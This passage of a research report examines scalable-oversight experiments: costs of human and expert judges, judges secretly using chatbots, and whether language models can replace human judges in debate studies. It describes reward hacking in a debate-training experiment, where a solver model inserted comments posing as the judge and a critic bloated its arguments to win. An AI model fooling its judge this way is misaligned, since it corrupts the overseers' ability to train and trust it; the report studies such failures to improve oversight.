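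The team shortlisted 158 of the 650, looking for clear, consistent answers and a balance of demographic groups. It then removed people who had finished too quickly or given thin answers. This left 68 judges for the consultancies, 34 from each side. For the debates, the team kept 51 of the 68, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best.

The final selection of judges makes the two protocols harder to compare. Judges in the debates were ten percentage points more accurate than judges in the consultancies, but they were also hand-picked and had already practised. Accuracy was similar beforehand, at 63.2% before the debates and 61.4% before the consultancies, so the selected judges apparently didn't know much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at using an argument. Randomly assigning the 68 judges to protocols would have removed this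 doubt.

Finding suitable lay judges was cheap, even though nine out of ten respondents dropped out during selection. The survey cost $1,480 in pay and $493.33 in platform fees, or about $29 for each of the 68 judges it produced.

### What experts charge

AI companies now hire many professionals to write difficult questions and correct models' answers, so experts' time has a visible market price. Mercor, an American company valued at $10 billion, is one of the largest suppliers of these experts. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article, collected rates from Mercor's advertisements in September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives rates that recruiters advertised in October.

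| Profession | Advertised pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |

These are advertised rates, and people may earn less. For ordinary data labelling, Dagens PS describes a company that promised at least €26 an hour, while workers in the industry reported getting as little as €3. The figures for professionals look more reliable. A doctor who works for Mercor said the hourly pay matched his medical salary, and an Italian lawyer said his assignments started at about $80. Mercor says it pays $111 an hour on average, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the average is around $125. The average for AI trainers in general is $31.

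A university might find experts for less, since some scientists would judge debates out of curiosity and PhD students usually cost less than professors. But a research team can't rely on goodwill when planning a study, so the market rate is a sensible starting point for a budget.

### A budget for 104 judges

Judging for 1,040 hours would cost $18,720 at Liu's rate of $18 an hour and $115,440 at Mercor's average of $111 an hour. Neither total includes fees, screening, training or dropout.

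Prolific's academic fee in Rahman's survey was one third of participants' pay. Mercor's markup seems to be similar. According to Dagens PS, the company's gross revenue passed $2 billion a year in June, and it pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, so clients would be paying roughly a third more than the experts receive.

Estimating the other items requires assumptions. Suppose the team screens 260 candidates for half an hour each and accepts 130, who each get two hours of training. Suppose also that 26 of them quit halfway through, after five hours of judging, and the team discards their data. The team pays everyone for all of this time.

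| | Hours | At $18 an hour | At $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by the 104 who finish | 1,040 | $18,720 | $115,440 |
| Judging by the 26 who quit | 130 | $2,340 | $14,430 |
| Training | 260 | $4,680 | $28,860 |
| Screening | 130 | $2,340 | $14,430 |
| Platform fee | | $9,360 | $57,720 |
| Total | 1,560 | $37,440 | $230,880 |

The additions double the cost in both columns. The total would be $353,600 with physicists at $170 an hour, $520,000 with physicians at the top of their range, and $832,000 with attorneys at $400. These totals exclude the researchers' salaries, the software and the answer key.

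Changing the study design saves more than negotiating lower pay. If each judge works under both protocols and 40 judges are enough, the total cost of experts falls to $88,800. With separate groups, the team could ask each judge for ten decisions instead of 20. That would lower the total to about $189,000 but raise the number of judges needed by 32, to 136. In a rare specialty, finding the extra judges may be harder than finding the money.

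### Finding experts and checking what they know

Foody said that AI laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the advertised rates suggest strong demand. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that one project can last weeks or months. An academic team offering 12 hours of work has to compete with these projects for experts.

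The same industry has made experts easier to find. Mercor now has over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network, and a team with enough money can hire from such a pool instead of writing to hospitals and law schools. People recruited this way will often have spent months looking for mistakes in models' answers. The physicians among them may be more sceptical than average, which could make them poor stand-ins for physicians in general but good ones for professional AI supervisors.

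Hagendorff and Fabi recommend using a few well-selected raters who each label a lot, preferably recruited outside crowdsourcing platforms. This is good advice for producing labels, but it is less suited to comparing protocols, which requires more judges.

Credentials are fairly easy to verify in professions with a public register, such as medicine in Britain or law in the United States. Recchia and colleagues used six licensed US attorneys, three for contract law and three for evidence law. Lojban experts are not licensed, so they chose reviewers by track record. Their main reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language and had produced its longest translated text. Even so, the second reviewer thought neither answer was grammatical in 18 of the 48 questions, because the Lojban community disagrees about one type of rule.

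Credentials only weakly predict how well someone will do on a particular set of questions. Nine doctors split the work of producing a second set of answers to the medical questions, and each matched the official answers 51% to 59% of the time. A newly qualified doctor who was not yet fully licensed and a foreign surgical resident tied for second place. But nobody answered more than 70 questions, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. Measuring one doctor's accuracy to within five points would take about 380 questions, or more than 180 hours at 29 minutes each, which is more testing than researchers can realistically do before hiring an expert.

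Experts' work is easier to check in programming, because a computer can do part of the checking. Surge AI recruited two programmers to assess each solution in one of the FindTheFlaws collections. They had to supply four test cases that the program passed or one that it failed. A university lecturer with a PhD in computer science settled the 32 problems, out of about 650, on which the two programmers disagreed with each other or both disagreed with the original label. Researchers can also ask experts to say when a question is outside their field. Recchia's team reassigned GPQA questions whenever a validator said this.

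Live sessions with human debaters make scarce experts even harder to schedule. Suppose a judge and two human debaters each have eight free hours in a 40-hour week, scattered at random. On average, all three will be free together for about one hour every three weeks. With models as debaters, the judge can use any of her eight hours. Rahman's judges questioned GPT-4o over three rounds, so each session was interactive but needed no other person present.

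### Judges who secretly use chatbots

Researchers who pay people for their judgments may receive answers written by a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded copying, pasting and keystrokes, and asked participants at the end whether they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as having used a chatbot for at least one written answer. On MTurk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person or group.

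MTurk workers judged stories for Parrish and colleagues before ChatGPT was released. A team repeating those experiments on MTurk today would have little reason to believe that people, rather than a language model, had made the judgments.

Other estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin cite one survey in which 34% of participants admitted using a chatbot, and an estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used one for a summarising task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by chatbots. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often than those with one or two, which suggests that the less experienced researchers had missed some.

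Even a modest amount of cheating makes an oversight experiment less sensitive. Suppose debate improves human accuracy by ten points over consultancy, but some judges copy the verdict of a chatbot that does equally well under both protocols. If 8% of judges do this, the measured gap shrinks to 9.2 points and the study needs about 18% more judgments. If 30% do, the gap shrinks to seven points and the study needs twice as many judgments. At the MTurk rate, the gap would be 1.6 points and the study would need almost 40 times as many. The chatbot could also create a false gap if it does better under one protocol than the other.

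Xu and Malkin's most reliable signs of AI use were copying text out of the survey and pasting at least ten words back in, pasting once for every written question, and admitting it. These signs suit written answers, but a judge in a debate experiment can show the transcript to a chatbot, read its verdict and click a button without pasting anything. If she photographs the screen with her phone, the software records nothing unusual. The 8% figure could therefore miss much of the cheating that matters here. However, choosing between two suspects takes so little effort that fewer people may bother to cheat.

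Reading-speed limits won't catch most of these judges. Suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Comprehension questions work better than one might expect, given that a chatbot can answer them easily. Suspected users answered only 67% correctly, compared with 91% for others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

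Asking participants not to use AI may also help. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific, they flagged none for AI use, compared with four of 50 in the basic version. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.12), but a request is free. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced estimated AI use, but the estimate was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Some participants appear to have switched off the code that recorded their typing.

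In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed chatbot answers, and 31 of these researchers had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. When they found suspect answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment. Researchers should preregister how they will handle suspect answers.

AI agents that operate a browser are a newer problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that participants may have an agent complete a whole study, and reports an alarming rate of apparently automated answers in a Prolific study without bot protection. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants, but they collected their data before such agents were widely available. The agents they tested, based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, often identified themselves as AI and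 declined surveys meant for people. A question addressed to AI systems would catch those agents, but someone determined to cheat could choose one that doesn't decline. The 8% measured in summer 2025 is probably out of date by late 2026.

Some experts also use chatbots to do the work they are paid for. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI output, and a spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing so. An expert paid $111 an hour has more to lose by being caught than someone paid $4.50 for a single task, but may also be better at hiding chatbot use. The damage is worst when experts are writing an answer key, because everyone else's answers would then be marked against the chatbot's mistakes.

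With only 104 judges, a team could watch the sessions over video. Watching all of them would take 1,040 hours of a researcher's time, about half a working year, but the team could watch a random sample instead. The team could also give every judge the same approved assistant and record how they use it. The experiment would then measure a person working with that assistant, which may be closer to how people will supervise AI.

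### Reusing expert work

Once experts have checked a set of answers, other teams can reuse it without paying for the checking again. FindTheFlaws is more useful than a plain answer key because it also describes the errors. In an ordinary debate experiment, a judge who rejects a wrong medical answer because the debater sounded arrogant scores the same as one who noticed the wrong drug dose. With FindTheFlaws, researchers can ask judges what was wrong and compare their replies with the experts' notes. This helps show whether a protocol teaches people to find mistakes or just to distrust certain styles of argument.

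The reliability of the annotations depends on how well the experts agree. In one dataset, at least two experts reviewed each of 4,843 sentences from arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written about law, surgery and Lojban. The team labelled 18% of the sentences ambiguous because only one reviewer had found a problem. Researchers can exclude those sentences, but this may remove the hardest cases to judge.

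The errors also come from old models. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their flawed solutions may differ from what a deceptive model would write, and models already match or beat individual experts on several of the collections. A written solution is fixed, so experiments still need a live debater who can change its account when a judge asks an awkward question. Published answers can also leak to judges and models. The team checked that the answers to its medical questions didn't appear on the first page of Google results in May 2024, but a judge with web access may find them now, and newer models may have seen them in training.

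Reusing an existing answer key saves a larger share of the budget when the judges are lay people than when they are experts. At 1.4 hours per usable question and $111 an hour, a key for 100 medical questions would cost about $20,600 including fees. That would be more than a third of the combined cost of key and judges if lay judges were hired for $37,440, but only about 8% if expert judges were hired for $230,880. A team that borrowed a key would still have to hire all 104 expert judges.

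## What it means for a model to stand in for a human judge

Replacing the 104 experts with a language model would remove nearly all of the $230,880 from the budget. Whether this is legitimate depends on the model's job, and papers on oversight often don't distinguish between two jobs. In some studies, researchers want to know how people would judge a set of debates, and they use a model to simulate those people because it is cheaper. In others, the model is the actual supervisor, and the experiment tests it because a developer intends to train a new system on its verdicts.

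### Simulating people and supervising models

A good simulation of a human judge makes the judgments people make, including their mistakes. If people accept a certain false argument 40% of the time, a model that never accepts it is a bad simulation, and researchers can discover this only from evidence about people. A good supervisor, by contrast, gives correct verdicts and keeps giving them while another model trains against it. Researchers can check this with an answer key, without knowing what a person would have said.

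Training a model judge on correct answers should make it a better supervisor, but may make it a worse stand-in for a human judge by removing the errors that made it resemble people. Training it on human verdicts would instead teach it those errors.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges so that it would emulate them. They also ran GPT-4o and a small Qwen model without personas, as automated supervisors. They asked how closely the persona judges simulated people and whether they outperformed them, though a judge that outperforms the people it imitates is, to that extent, simulating them inaccurately.

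### Four grades of agreement

Saying that a model "agrees with human judges" can mean at least four things. The least demanding is agreement on ranking, which means that if people judge better with debate than with consultancy, the model does too. This is enough to choose which protocols to test with people. Agreement on effect size means that if debate adds ten points to people's accuracy, it adds about ten to the model's. A team needs this to choose a sample size or to decide whether debate is worth its cost.

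Agreement on errors means that people and the model go wrong on the same questions when they read the same transcripts. Researchers need this agreement if they want to use a model to learn which arguments mislead people. It also helps statistical methods that supplement a few human verdicts with many model verdicts.

Agreement under optimisation concerns transcripts that do not exist yet, because debaters trained to win change their arguments to suit the judge. A model agrees with people in this sense if the same tricks start to work on both and their accuracy rises or falls by a similar amount. This kind of agreement ultimately matters most because debate is a proposal for training AI systems.

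If a model judge makes exactly the same errors as people under every protocol, it must also produce the same effect sizes and the same ranking of protocols. But even perfect agreement on existing transcripts doesn't guarantee agreement once a debater is trained to persuade the judge, because the debater may find a weakness that none of those transcripts exposed.

The following data are invented. Ten questions each appear once as a consultancy and once as a debate. For simplicity, the consultant always defends the false answer. The liar relies on jargon in half the questions and on long speeches in the other half. The columns for people show the majority verdict.

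| Question | Liar's method | People, consultancy | People, debate | Model, consultancy | Model, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jargon | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | Jargon | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | Jargon | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | Jargon | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | Jargon | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | Length | right | right | wrong | wrong |
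| 7 | Length | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | Length | right | right | wrong | right |
| 9 | Length | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | Length | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

A team that had only the model's columns would correctly conclude that debate beats consultancy by 20 points with human judges. It would also wrongly conclude that long speeches cause the human judges' remaining mistakes. If capping the length of speeches fixed the model's mistakes on questions 6 and 7, the model would score 100% in debates, but people would still score 80%.

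Training debaters to win widens the difference between the model and human judges. The model misjudges two of the five debates in which the liar is long-winded and none of the five in which the liar uses jargon. A debater trained against the model would therefore learn to be long-winded in every debate. At the same error rates, the model's accuracy would drop to 60%, while people reading the same debates would judge them all correctly. A debater trained against people would use jargon in every debate and reduce their accuracy to 60%, but an experiment with only the model as judge would never produce that debater.

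A simple agreement rate can hide all this. In the invented debates, people and the model give the same verdict on six questions out of ten. Two judges with unrelated errors would agree on 68% of questions if each were right 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and on 82% if each were right 90% of the time. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of similar errors when both judges are usually right.

Differences between the model's errors and people's can help with supervision, though not with simulation. A developer who rechecked the four debates where people and the model disagreed would find every mistake either made.

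Real judgments can also agree in one respect and differ in another. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with human annotators who rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with the annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. More capable models also didn't reliably match the annotators better, since two small Qwen models matched them more closely than GPT-4o did.

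### Google DeepMind's experiments of 2024

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used models in every role and described the judges as "stand-ins for human judges". The team gave lower cost and faster iteration as their reasons. Using models let them test 128 questions from each of nine collections, under several protocols and with many variations, in about five million model calls.

The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three of the nine collections of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden text, so any capability gap between debater and judge had to come from the models themselves. The ninth contained questions about images.

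Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but debate did not always improve on judging unaided. When there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though every judge did best when it could read the article. On the five collections without hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = .037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = .1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the weakest and strongest judges, did better unaided. The team considered the other two judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

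The team also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose itself. Under open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Under open debate, they caught that debater's mistakes much more often but accepted its correct answers somewhat less often. *Confirmation bias* reports a similar benefit among human judges, with no drop in how often they accepted correct answers.

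The modest results on mathematics and logic could reflect a weakness of debate or of the judges. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) blamed the judges in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their team's work. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good to them, but the models were "not very good at judging debates". They were training model judges "to be better proxies of human judges". A member of the team told a reader that model judges allowed faster research, but that the team imagined having human judges when aligning a model in practice. They would want "significantly more validation of the LLM judges" before using models for that purpose.

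If that diagnosis is right, the study gives little reason to think people would gain nothing from debates about mathematics. But debate's consistent advantage over consultancy might also be smaller with people, even if debate still did better, because any opponent looks valuable when the judge is easily led by a single adviser.

### Comparing protocols without participants

If models are acceptable substitutes for human judges, researchers can test a new protocol in an afternoon. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides a software package for this. A researcher writes the protocol as a short program, chooses models to argue and to judge, and runs the protocol on questions with known answers.

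They also propose a replacement for judge accuracy, which can reward a judge who always agrees under open consultancy. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so such a judge would score over 90% while exercising no oversight at all. Their measure, the agent score difference, instead asks how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

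ASD = log p₁ − log p₂

Here p₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. If the judge fully believes whatever the AI argues, both are 1 and the score is 0, because the AI does as well by lying as by being honest.

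Pallavi Sudhir's team tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. To avoid infinite values, they used a variant of the score, which by their formula equals 2(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the judge gave to the correct and incorrect answers. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37. On average, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of about 85% after a debate, 81% with no help, and 58% after consultancies, half of which were honest.

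When advisers are assigned evenly to true and false answers, this variant is the judge's average probability for the correct answer on a different scale, so both measures would rank debate and ordinary consultancy the same way. The variant has an advantage when advisers choose their own answers and are mostly honest, as current models are.

The judge did far worse when it could question a consultant than when it read a single one-sided argument, which scored 1.23. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that conversation makes the judge, or at least GPT-4o mini, easier to manipulate. The instructions to the advisers also differed, so questioning may not be the whole cause. Questioning might well harm a weak model but help people, by exposing misunderstandings like the one in Irving and Askell's computer-science debate. In that case, even the benchmark's ranking of the two methods would be wrong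 for human judges.

### A model judge as the supervisor

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described the aim of DeepMind's oversight research as enabling "weak overseers to provide good incentives to strong AI systems during training". A weak overseer does not have to be a person. Most of the team's recent experiments on debate were still unpublished at the time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They kept the judge frozen, meaning that training never changed it. They knew the correct answers but used them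 only for measurement.

In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without the critic, the solver learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

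Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the performance gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

This is a gain of only two percentage points. The team rightly considers it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

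The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way. But a 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

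The judge in this experiment was a model, and several of the findings could be different with people. Few human judges would accept a solution because it contained a comment, written in the judge's own voice, saying that the judge was convinced. The baseline might therefore perform better with people, leaving less for debate to improve. The word limit is also fitted to one model's bias toward length, and Liu's detective experiment left it uncertain whether verbosity sways people at all. Finally, a trick that fools a frozen model on the first problem will still fool it on the thousandth, whereas a person might learn to recognize it.

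The gap between judge and solver was small as well. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems on its own. It also shared much of its architecture and training data with the solver. Kenton's team list this overlap as a difference from people overseeing superhuman AI, but they add that earlier models may judge later ones, in which case the set-up is realistic. For a developer with that plan, the lack of human judges is not a flaw. The experiment covered only mathematics with checkable answers, which is a more serious limitation, because for tasks without an answer key someone still has to establish that the judge is right.

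### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic doesn't help every model judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models. In each pair, a stronger model proposed and criticised solutions, and a weaker one judged them. Three pairs worked on programming problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

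The team scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 14.0 points for one programming pair, and by 14.0 and 15.7 points for the two puzzle pairs. A simpler judge prompt cut the programming gain to 7.3 points. The other two programming pairs showed no significant change (+1.4 and −0.2 points).

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges largely stopped checking once a critic appeared. Among the correct verdicts the team reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies but only 16% to 31% of those from debates, where it summarised the critic's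 objection as testimony instead. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges checked in at least 78% of cases.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more, and five pairs are a small basis for a general rule. Researchers could still study the second condition in people. Recchia's freelancers often deferred to GPT-4 when their research found nothing against it, and a debate experiment could record whether judges test a critic's claim or just count it as a vote against. The team also found that rebuttals added nothing to the critic's first statement. Researchers would need to check this with people before dropping the later rounds, since human judges may need the time to understand the dispute.

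### Why models may judge differently from people

A model can often answer the question before the debate begins, because its training data may have included the relevant textbook or even the question itself. This changes the measured effect of debate even if debate helps people and models equally on questions they can't already answer. Suppose that, on two-option questions a judge can't answer unaided, debate raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. People who can't answer any of the questions gain 20 points. A model that can already answer 60% of them and guesses on the rest goes from 80% to 88%, a gain of only eight points. The model still ranks protocols in the same order as people would, but the differences it shows are smaller. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions on which people and the model have the same unaided accuracy, although the two may still get different questions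 right.

Models also differ from people in what they have practised. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that developers' fine-tuning favours direct questions, which make up most user requests and standard tests, and that weighing two opposed arguments is therefore less familiar to models. In their experiments, telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. They guessed that weak judges were replacing the debaters' good reasoning with their own worse reasoning. Training judges on debates might fix this, but training them on the right answers would make them better supervisors without necessarily making them more like people.

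The judges in that study were also biased. They often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under other protocols. The two Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. A person could not have that bias in quite the same form. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even leading models change their criteria when they see different pairs of answers to the same question. Having the model write down its criteria first reduced the problem substantially. People are inconsistent too, but writing down criteria might not work equally well for them.

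A model doesn't get tired, bored or keen to finish, so it can't show how a protocol holds up in a human judge's third hour. Its evaluations can still get worse in a way that looks like fatigue. During the baseline runs of 2026, the model judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself never changed, so the solver must have learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny. A break, which might help a tired person, would therefore make no difference.

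Finally, people differ from each other much more than repeated runs of one model do. A thousand verdicts from GPT-4o mini all come from one judge, so they can't be used to measure how much a protocol's benefit varies between judges. Rahman's team tried to create that variety by giving GPT-4o personas. But a persona includes only what the researchers wrote in it, such as a person's age and opinion of vaccines, and two people who match on all of it can still differ greatly in how carefully they read.

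## Whether model judges reproduce human results

Three experiments have given people and language models the same judging task under both debate and consultancy. In two of them, the models ranked the protocols as people did, but the difference was larger for the models. In the third, debate made people more accurate and several models less accurate. Only one of the three compared human and model verdicts claim by claim, and none trained debaters against a model judge and then showed the debates to people.

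### Questions about hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used models from 2023, so its accuracy figures are out of date, but its comparison with people is still useful. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story from QuALITY and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments and verified quotations. The team recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their answers best. These 21 made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the main test.

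| | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Both people and the model were most accurate with debate and least accurate with no help, so their rankings match, which is the least demanding of the four grades. Whether the effect sizes also match depends on the baseline. Debate beat no help by 28 points for both. That match may be partly luck, because the team measured people's unaided accuracy on only 24 questions. Debate beat consultancy by 22 points for the model but only 10 for people. The model scored barely above chance with a consultant, probably because it tended to accept whichever answer the consultant argued for.

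By the usual sample-size formula, a team planning a human study that expected the same gap as the model's would collect 70 judgments per protocol. Detecting the human gap takes about 220, so a study with 70 would have roughly 36% power.

Smaller design choices also affected people and models differently. Letting judges question the debaters lowered the models' accuracy but did not change people's. A team that tested this only on models would have dropped a feature that does not make people less accurate. People were slightly underconfident after debates, while GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident. The order of the answers hardly affected people but had a large effect on GPT-3.5.

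GPT-4 Turbo judged much better from quotations alone than from quotations with arguments. People also did slightly better without the arguments in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, but the difference was not significant.

Khan's team also found some evidence that training a model to judge well can differ from training it to judge as people do. They trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Its accuracy rose when it learned only the correct answers and fell when it learned to reproduce people's written reasoning. The team measured only accuracy, so the second version may have come to resemble human judges more closely even though it judged less accurately.

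### More persuasive debaters

The paper's title refers to a second set of experiments, in which the team varied how persuasive the debaters were. In the strongest setting, a debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a copy of GPT-4 Turbo that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing one. The team then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament with model judges and gave them ratings like those of chess players. A lead of d points predicts that a debater will win this share of its matches:

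1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With model judges, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. Higher-rated consultants made verdicts less accurate. A small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, found that debate can still be effective without optimising the debaters for persuasiveness.

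Khan and colleagues tested whether the ratings carried over to people by collecting 519 human judgments of debates between weaker models. The main debater had a rating of 141, and the two weaker ones, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, had ratings of 79 and −60. As the model results predicted, people were less accurate with either weaker debater than with the main one. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though those two were further apart in rating than Claude 2.1 and the main debater. By the rating formula, model judges would prefer Claude 2.1 to GPT-3.5 in 69% of matches, and the main debater to Claude 2.1 in only 59%.

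The team concludes that different things persuade people and models, which may well be true, but the evidence is weak. Each debate set two copies of one model against each other, so accuracy depended on how much better that model argued for true answers than for false ones. Two models can differ in overall persuasiveness and still have the same advantage when arguing for true answers.

Selecting speeches had no obvious benefit for people either. Human accuracy was between 86% and 92% in every trial with GPT-4 debaters, including the first, which used no selection. The questions and the versions of GPT-4 changed between trials, and accuracy this high leaves little room to improve, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

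These experiments come closest to testing agreement under optimisation, because people judged arguments that a model had chosen for their effect on models. However, picking the best of 16 speeches applies much weaker optimisation pressure than training. The detective study by Liu and colleagues adds a little evidence, since manipulations that the team had screened on models also worked on people, but it can't show how many manipulations work only on models or only on people.

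### Judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued each side, citing reference sources. The judges included mainstream and sceptical people, as well as GPT-4o with matching personas. In one version of the experiment, the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it. The conference version of the paper also covers claims about climate change.

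| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |

All five kinds of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, so people and models again ranked the two methods the same way. Debate's advantage was 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen, an exaggeration also seen in the hidden-story experiment. The human figure is uncertain because the recruitment process made the two human groups hard to compare.

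The models without personas came within a point of people's accuracy, while those given personas to imitate people were seven or eight points more accurate than people. It is unclear why a description of a person, often a sceptic, should make GPT-4o a better judge of claims about COVID-19. The debaters can't have caused most of the difference by adapting to the persona, because hiding it from them lowered accuracy by only about a point. Rahman's team present the higher accuracy as a promising sign for automated supervision, which is reasonable, but it is also evidence against the personas as simulations of people.

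The team reran the claims that people had judged and counted how often GPT-4o reached the same verdict, to test whether it made the same errors. After debates, plain GPT-4o agreed with people on 67.9% of claims, significantly more than 50%. But two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims even if their errors were unrelated, so the observed agreement is only about ten points above that baseline. The persona judges agreed with people on 66.1% of claims, about five points above the roughly 61% that their higher accuracy would predict if errors were unrelated. If GPT-4o was as accurate on the rerun claims as in the main comparison, the personas made its errors less like people's.

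In consultancy, by contrast, plain GPT-4o agreed with people on 52.2% of claims, about the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. With personas, agreement rose to 64.7%, which is more than accuracy alone could explain. The team infers that capturing the variety of human judgment requires personas in consultancy but not in debate. A simpler explanation is that people and models agree more after debates partly because both are right more often. The natural comparison for all these rates is how often two people with similar beliefs agree about the same claim.

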